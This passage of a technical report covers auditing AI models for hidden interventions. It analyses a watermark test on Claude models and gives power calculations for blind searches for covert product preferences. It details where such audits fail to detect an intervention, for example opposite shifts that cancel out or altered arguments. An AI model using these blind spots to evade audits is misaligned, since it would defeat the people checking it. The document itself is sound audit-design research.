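With 50 answers per cell, the planned test raised a false alarm in all five simulated repetitions on the unmarked model. S was between 3 and 6 without the watermark and between 7 and 9 with it. Fable's score of 4 would fall in the unmarked range, although another company's model may not be a good guide to Claude. The two unmarked Claude models gave a much better baseline, but Fable could still have had a preference that they lacked.

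### What changed when Anthropic marked the controls

By November 8, Anthropic's table listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as marked too. Desyatirikov repeated the test on both with the same prompts and added two newer models that had been marked since release. The filter refused none of the requests.

| Model | Month | Listed as marked | S | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | yes | 4 | 0.57 |
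| Sonnet 5 | September | no | 1 | 0.12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | yes | 4 | 0.47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | no | 1 | 0.07 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | yes | 0 | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | yes | 5 | 0.48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | yes | 0 | 0.39 |

Sonnet 5's shift rose from 0.12 to 0.47, and its pattern nearly matched Fable's. Both models wrote "kiwis" 20 to 23 percentage points more often than average when the number ended in 1, and 27 to 30 points less often when it ended in 5. The correlation between the two models across all nine digits was 0.86. Models that share a key and divide numbers into the same tokens should favour the same fruit after the same digit, and Anthropic's token counts suggest that these models divide the number in the same way.

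(The two patterns already had a correlation of 0.53 in September. With only nine digits, chance produces a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.)

This is the best evidence in the audit. A stable preference of the model can't explain why the pattern appeared between September and November, and a filter that refused nothing can't have created it. Anthropic may have changed something else about Sonnet 5 in those two months, but that change would also have had to produce Fable's pattern. Still, the planned test gave a p-value of 0.016, above the limit of 0.01, so this result too was formally inconclusive. Sonnet 5.5 met all the conditions for a detection.

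The score can miss a shift, as it did with Haiku 5.5. The model chose "kiwis" about three quarters of the time, so few cells deviated enough to count and S was zero. Yet its shift was 0.39, and its pattern correlated with Fable's at 0.89.

Haiku 4.5 is harder to explain, because the test found no sign of a watermark in either the score or the shift. The watermark may not have been active yet. An earlier version of Anthropic's table, from shortly before November 10, gives Haiku 4.5 only one tick and Sonnet 5 three. That one tick probably stood for signed data attached to files, not for a text watermark. Anthropic may have updated the table just before the re-check and the software later. But Desyatirikov reports that Haiku 4.5 was on the list on the day of the test, so the test could equally have missed an active watermark.

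Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift. Only Anthropic's detector can show whether the answers are watermarked, and Desyatirikov has asked for access to it.

### How much help the auditor had

Desyatirikov knew much more than a tester in a blind search would. Anthropic had named the watermarking method, Google had published its code, and every text Fable wrote was supposed to carry the mark. Desyatirikov could therefore plant the same kind of watermark in an open model, find out why the original test could fail, and design a prompt around the problem. The first ten tests still found nothing, and the final run on Fable was inconclusive after 4,965 answers. Someone with the key may need only a page or two of ordinary text to detect the watermark.

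Someone who didn't know the method could easily have misread the ten tests that detected nothing as evidence that Fable was unmarked. Those tests ruled out only watermarks that would have been active where the model chose a fruit. A blind search has the same limitation on a larger scale, because the tester doesn't know which choices the intervention affects or what might switch it off.

It would have been just as easy to make the opposite mistake. The test with two lines raised an alarm on Fable with a p-value of 0.001, and only the same alarm on Haiku showed that it was false. If a company applies a hidden intervention to all its models, there is no unmarked model from that company to use for this comparison.

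The comparison of Sonnet 5 before and after marking worked because Anthropic had announced it would mark its older models and updated its list when it did. A company that secretly favours a hotel chain would not announce when it starts. An auditor could still save answers to the same prompts every month and look for a sudden change, but would have to choose the prompts without knowing to ask about hotels.

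## Power calculations for a blind search

An auditor who wants to save an assistant's answers every month has to decide how many to save and which prompts to send. A power calculation helps the auditor decide before sending the first query, because it shows how often a given test would detect an intervention of a given size. The auditor also has to settle the details of the test in advance, because a pattern chosen after seeing the data is weak evidence.

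Take an auditor who suspects that a shopping assistant secretly favours product A over the similar product B. The company built the assistant on an open model, so the auditor can run the original for comparison. The plan could look like this:

| Decision | Choice in this audit |
|---|---|
| Baseline | How often the original model recommends A |
| Error in the baseline | None, for now |
| Class of interventions | Anything that changes how often the assistant recommends A |
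| Smallest effect that matters | 2 percentage points |
| Unit of independence | One prompt, with all responses to it |
| Number of hypotheses | One |
| Error rates | False positive rate of 5%, power of 80% |
| Refusals | Count them separately; no verdict if they exceed 3% |

### A difference of two points

Suppose the original model recommends A in 50% of its responses and the assistant does so in 52%. Over a million conversations, this small difference gives A 20,000 extra recommendations. For a test that looks for a preference in either direction, the number of responses needed from each system is

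n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the two z-values are 1.960 and 0.842. This gives

n = 2.802² × (0.2500 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The auditor therefore needs 9,800 responses from the assistant and 9,800 from the original model. If the auditor knew the baseline was exactly 50%, about 4,900 responses from the assistant and none from the original model would be enough.

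The required sample size depends most on the size of the preference. The auditor would need 385 responses per arm if the assistant chose A 60% of the time, and about 39,200 if it chose A 51% of the time. Nobody knows the size of a secret preference beforehand, so a plan designed for 52% may collect 25 times more data than necessary. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), which addresses a similar problem in checking privacy guarantees, suggests choosing the sample size during the test. This requires a test designed for repeated looks at the data, because with an ordinary test every look adds another chance of a false alarm.

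### What a repeated prompt is worth

The formula assumes independent responses, but auditors usually write a limited number of prompts and send each one many times. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other. If a prompt mentions long flights, for example, the model may lean towards the product with the better battery every time.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With m responses per prompt, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many responses as the formula gives, a factor called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's work on surveys that sample several people from the same neighbourhood.

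For 20 responses per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which raises the requirement to about 28,400 responses per arm. Fewer repetitions would be more efficient:

| Responses per prompt | Design effect | Responses per arm | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 13,700 | 2,750 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 28,400 | 1,420 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 106,900 | 1,070 |

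However many times the auditor repeats a prompt, the responses provide no more information than 1/ρ independent responses, which is ten in this case. The audit therefore needs at least 980 different prompts per arm. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme example in which a language model's ten ratings of the same item provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

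An auditor might collect 9,800 responses per arm from 490 prompts and mistakenly treat them all as independent. The test would then have a false positive rate of about 25% instead of 5%. A correct analysis of the same data would restore the 5% rate but have only 38% power.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, used 120 prompts with 20 responses each and measured a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. At that correlation, the product audit would need about 57,900 responses per arm.

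*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data on how many brands a model names in an answer. The published reliability figures imply a ρ of about 0.83 for 250 different questions, and about 0.07, with a wide margin of error, for five versions of a single question about gifts. Żatuchin belongs to a company whose product uses this method. The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of repetitions, which Żatuchin withdrew because they came from synthetic data. The corrected version recommends measuring the variation in a pilot study first. For the analysis, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions separately from the rest.

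The prompts may not be independent either. If the auditor generates 1,420 prompts from 30 templates, responses to the same template may be alike. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) raises this problem for safety tests and adds that counting prompts answers a different question from counting responses. In one published test with five responses per prompt, 4 of 328 prompts led to at least one failure. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response is what matters to users, but it can't be calculated because the published result doesn't include how many of the 1,640 responses failed.

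Sending the same prompts to both systems recovers most of the loss. A prompt about long flights will probably push both systems towards the same product, so its effect largely disappears when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for such paired comparisons. If the two systems' preferences have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the auditor needs 540 shared prompts with 20 responses each, which is 10,800 responses per arm instead of 28,400.

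Miller also recommends using next-token probabilities where possible, because they remove the random variation between responses. If the assistant named its product immediately and the company disclosed the probabilities, about 98 shared prompts would be enough. But few assistants name a product immediately, and one that reasons before it recommends has no single probability to use.

### Ten thousand topics

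So far, the auditor has known which two products to ask about. In a blind search, the company might favour a brand of headphones, a hotel chain, a political party or anything else. Suppose there are 10,000 possible topics, each with its own pair of options, and an intervention shifts the choice by 2 percentage points in at least one of them.

Testing every topic at a false positive rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction lowers the rate to 5 in a million per topic, which raises the first z-value from 1.960 to 4.565. Each topic then needs

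n = (4.565 + 0.842)² × 0.4996 / 0.02² ≈ 36,500

independent responses per arm. For all topics and both arms, the total is about 730 million. At one response per second, collecting them would take 23 years. With 20 responses per prompt and a design effect of 2.9, the total would exceed 2 billion.

The correction accounts for only a small part of this increase, since it raises the number of responses needed per topic by less than a factor of four. The rest comes from needing new responses on every topic, because answers about headphones contain no information about hotels. By contrast, a key holder searching a text for a marked passage runs every test on the same text.

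The auditor can save a great deal by making assumptions about the intervention:

| Method | Total responses | Assumption or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test every topic with Bonferroni | 730 million | None about the number of affected topics |
| Control the false discovery rate | 477 million | 100 affected topics; about one alarm in 20 is false |
| Screen in two stages | 280 million | The effect stays the same between stages |
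| Test 200 random topics | 10 million | At least 100 affected topics; most remain unidentified |
| Pool all topics | 20,000 | The same shift, in the same direction, on every topic |

The false discovery rate is the average share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen limit by ranking the p-values and using a more lenient threshold when many are small. If 100 topics are affected and the limit is 5%, the auditor can expect to find 80 of them along with about four false alarms. With only one affected topic, the procedure is practically as strict as Bonferroni. It guarantees the limit only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

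In two-stage screening, the auditor first collects about 10,500 responses per arm on each topic and keeps the topics with a p-value below 10%. About 1,000 unaffected topics will pass by chance. The auditor then collects 35,200 new responses per arm on each remaining topic and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of remaining topics. Each stage has a power of 89.4%, which gives 80% overall. The second stage must use new data because the first stage selected topics partly on chance variation in their results.

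Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much such a second check helps. They searched for groups of questions on which a language model makes more errors, choosing candidates on one half of the data and checking them on the other. To find the false alarm rate, they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. With 41 candidate patterns, their method still selected at least one pattern in 23.0% of trials, and the second check reduced this to 8.5%. For Benjamini–Hochberg, the rates were 4.6% before the second check and 1.4% after it.

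An auditor can instead test a random sample of topics, but this is likely to reveal an intervention only if it affects enough of them. If at least 1% of topics are affected, a sample of 200 will probably include one or two of them, giving the auditor an 80% chance of at least one alarm. The test would almost certainly miss a preference confined to a single hotel chain.

Pooling needs the fewest responses but makes the strongest assumption, which is that the intervention shifts many topics in the same direction. If only 100 of the 10,000 topics are affected, the average shift falls from 2 points to 0.02, and the pooled test needs 196 million responses. If half of the affected topics shift towards the first option and half towards the second, the average shift is zero and the pooled test cannot detect the intervention with any number of responses.

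The auditor has to count every test, including those that found nothing. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for all comparisons between models, not just the ones a user might report. Repeating an audit every month also adds tests. If each audit has an uncorrected false positive rate of 5%, twelve monthly audits have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

### When the baseline is one point off

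Suppose an auditor assumes that an assistant without an intervention would recommend A 50% of the time, but the true figure is 51%. After 40,000 independent responses, the standard error is 0.5/√40,000 = 0.0025, so the expected z-score is

z = (0.51 − 0.50) / 0.0025 = 4

A result like this would normally occur about once in 16,000 tests, but here there is no intervention. With 400,000 responses, the expected z-score rises to 12.6, so more data makes the false alarm more convincing.

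A second arm avoids this problem only if the original model behaves as the assistant would without the intervention. The company may have quantised the model or added a harmless instruction to keep answers short, and either change could move the preference by a point. Żatuchin warns that a provider can also change its safety filters or the way it groups requests without announcing a new version. Two arms run in different months may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to any product.

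Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, met this problem when testing whether language models had seen exam questions during training. In one experiment, the seen and unseen texts came from different sources. A simple classifier could tell them apart without using the language model, with an AUC of 0.95, so a difference in the model's behaviour was weak evidence of prior exposure. In another experiment, training on the answers alone appeared to have an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. The effect disappeared when they compared the model with one that had received the same amount of extra training without those answers.

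An auditor can estimate some of the baseline error by comparing the original model with itself across separate runs, but a few runs may not be enough. *Phantom Gains* (2026) measured how much an unchanged model appears to change between evaluations. With only four of its eleven baseline runs, the estimate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098, depending on which four were used. These comparisons also can't reveal an error that affects all runs equally.

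If the baseline could be wrong by up to 1 point, the auditor should raise an alarm only for a shift that is significantly larger than 1 point. An actual shift of 2 points exceeds that margin by 1 point, so the audit needs four times as much data, or about 39,200 independent responses per arm. If the baseline could be wrong by 2 points, no sample is large enough to detect a 2-point shift reliably.

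### Answers that never arrive

Refusals can create an apparent preference. Suppose the assistant chooses A and B equally often, but a safety filter blocks 2.5% of the answers that recommend A and 10% of those that recommend B. A then makes up 0.4875 / (0.4875 + 0.45) = 52% of the remaining answers, which is the shift the auditor is looking for. Asking again until every prompt has 20 valid answers keeps the sample size constant but doesn't remove this bias.

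The auditor can calculate the worst case by assuming that all the missing answers would have recommended B. If A has 52% of the remaining answers, its share of all answers could then be 50% or lower once refusals exceed 3.8%. The audit plan therefore sets the limit at 3%, which leaves a small margin. Refusal rates can be far higher. Desyatirikov found that between 0.1% and 96% of requests to Claude Fable 5.1 led to refusals, depending on the type of prompt and the digits in it.

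The analysis also needs a rule for responses that recommend both products or neither. In Żatuchin's data on gift recommendations, two of the three models named almost no brands, so recommendations for male and female recipients could be compared for only one model.

### How many alarms are true

Most alarms can be false even when a test has a low false positive rate. Suppose 1 text in 10,000 carries an intervention, and a test has a power of 90% and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Among 100 million texts, 10,000 are altered, and the test flags 9,000 of them. It also flags about 9,999 of the unaltered texts, so only 9,000 of the 18,999 alarms (47%) are correct.

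At a false positive rate of 1 in a million, 99% of alarms would be true, but at 1 in 1,000 only 8% would be. Tests without a key rarely have a reliable false positive rate below 1 in 1,000, so an alarm about a single text is weak evidence of an intervention if interventions are this rare.

A second test helps if it uses new text from the same source. With the same error rates, it would confirm 8,100 of the 9,000 true alarms but only about one of the 9,999 false ones. Repeating the test on the same text would give the same result.

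An auditor can also use the number of alarms to detect that some texts are altered, without learning which ones. In 100,000 unaltered texts, the test raises about 10 false alarms. If 1 text in 10,000 is altered, it raises about 9 more. An auditor who treats 16 or more alarms as significant has a false positive rate of just under 5% and a power of about 79%. However, if the test's false positive rate per text is 2 in 10,000 instead of 1, unaltered texts alone will produce about 20 alarms.

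### Planting interventions to measure power

Sample-size formulas can be badly wrong for complicated tests. Shihab and colleagues used one to calculate how many texts their test needed for a power of 80%. In all nine experiments that passed their validity checks, the actual power was lower, between 1% and 74%. They then simulated the complete test to choose the sample size, which gave a power between 78.5% and 92% in eight experiments. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the required power, so the method produced no sample size. The formula had given 22 texts for that experiment, which resulted in a power of 1%.

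An auditor can do the same for a blind search by planting interventions and counting how many the test finds:

1. Fix the prompts, the scoring, the alarm threshold and the rule for refusals, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Run the complete test many times on the unaltered system to measure its false positive rate.
3. Plant interventions of several kinds, such as a hidden instruction, additional training, a change to the logits and a push on the internal activations. Use several strengths of each.
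4. Ask a second team to plant other kinds that the designers of the test have never seen.
5. For each kind and strength, repeat the whole audit with new responses and record how often it raises an alarm.
6. Plot power against strength for each kind, and read off the minimum detectable effect, which is the strength at which power reaches 80%.

Running more simulated audits makes the estimated power curve more precise. If the true power is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 simulated audits and 1.3 points with 1,000. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) used 1,000 simulations for each effect size. It avoided the usual formulas because they ignore correlations within groups, and its experiment had only 12 groups.

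For a closed model, the auditor can plant simple interventions in saved responses. For example, changing a random 4% of the recommendations for B into recommendations for A raises A's share from 50% to 52%. This requires no new queries, but it is a crude imitation, because a real instruction to promote A might also change the reasons given, the length of the answer and the number of refusals.

For the audit of products A and B, we can calculate the power a simulation should find. The table assumes 28,400 responses per arm, 20 for each prompt, with ρ = 0.1 and different prompts in the two arms:

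| Planted intervention | Average shift towards A | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point on every prompt | 1 point | 29% |
| 2 points on every prompt | 2 points | 80% |
| 3 points on every prompt | 3 points | 99% |
| 20 points on a tenth of the prompts | 2 points | 78% |
| 20 points towards A on a tenth, 20 towards B on another tenth | 0 | 5% |
| Better arguments for A, but the same choices | 0 | 5% |

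The test has a minimum detectable effect of 2 points for a uniform preference and slightly more than 20 points for one that affects a tenth of the prompts. It has no minimum detectable effect for the last two interventions, because its power equals the false positive rate however strong they are. A different test, such as one that compares the variation between prompts or the wording of the arguments, could detect them but would have its own weaknesses.

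### What a test without an alarm can rule out

Suppose the audit raises no alarm and A's share is 0.5 points higher in the assistant than in the original. With 28,400 responses per arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9 points, so the auditor has good evidence against an average shift of 2 points or more. With only 1,000 independent responses per arm, the interval for the same difference runs from −3.9 to 4.9 points. This smaller audit also raises no alarm, but it couldn't have reliably detected a shift smaller than about 6 points.

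Repantis and colleagues tested 41 possible error patterns on 115 questions from a public benchmark and confirmed none. They then planted a pattern in simulated data of the same size. Their method confirmed a difference of 15 percentage points in only 3.8% of trials, and reached 80% power only when the difference was 46 to 47 points. Without the simulation, a reader might have taken the original null result as evidence that the model's errors followed none of these patterns.

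Even a large observed difference can be inconclusive. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a difference of 27.6 points between two kinds of wording for one model, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the paper neither claims the effect nor rules it out.

An auditor who wants to certify that an assistant has no preference above 2 points should plan an equivalence test from the start. Its null hypothesis is a shift of at least 2 points, rather than no shift, and the data have to reject it in both directions. If the true shift is zero, the test needs about 10,700 independent responses per arm for 80% power. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same 2-point margin to check published claims that compressing a model did not affect its accuracy. It labels a claim underpowered, rather than false, if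 the sample was too small to support it.

These calculations apply only to a stated class of interventions. No sample size can guarantee a given power against every intervention, because altered and unaltered texts may have the same distribution. Shihab and colleagues make this point about their own problem. Text with an undetectable watermark is almost impossible to distinguish from unaltered text with any feasible test that doesn't use the key. Other interventions, like the weakest watermark in Desyatirikov's experiments, leave a trace that a particular test can't detect.

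Averaging power over many kinds of intervention doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which kinds the tester includes. The median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported would have been lower if they had included more changes as mild as the one from 32 to 16 bits.

Testing on interventions that the designers have never seen gives a fairer estimate of the test's power, but the second team can only plant kinds it can think of. If the test detects eight of ten such kinds, the 95% confidence interval for the share it can detect runs from 44% to 97%. That interval is valid only if the ten kinds are a random sample of the interventions companies use, and nobody has a list of those to sample from.
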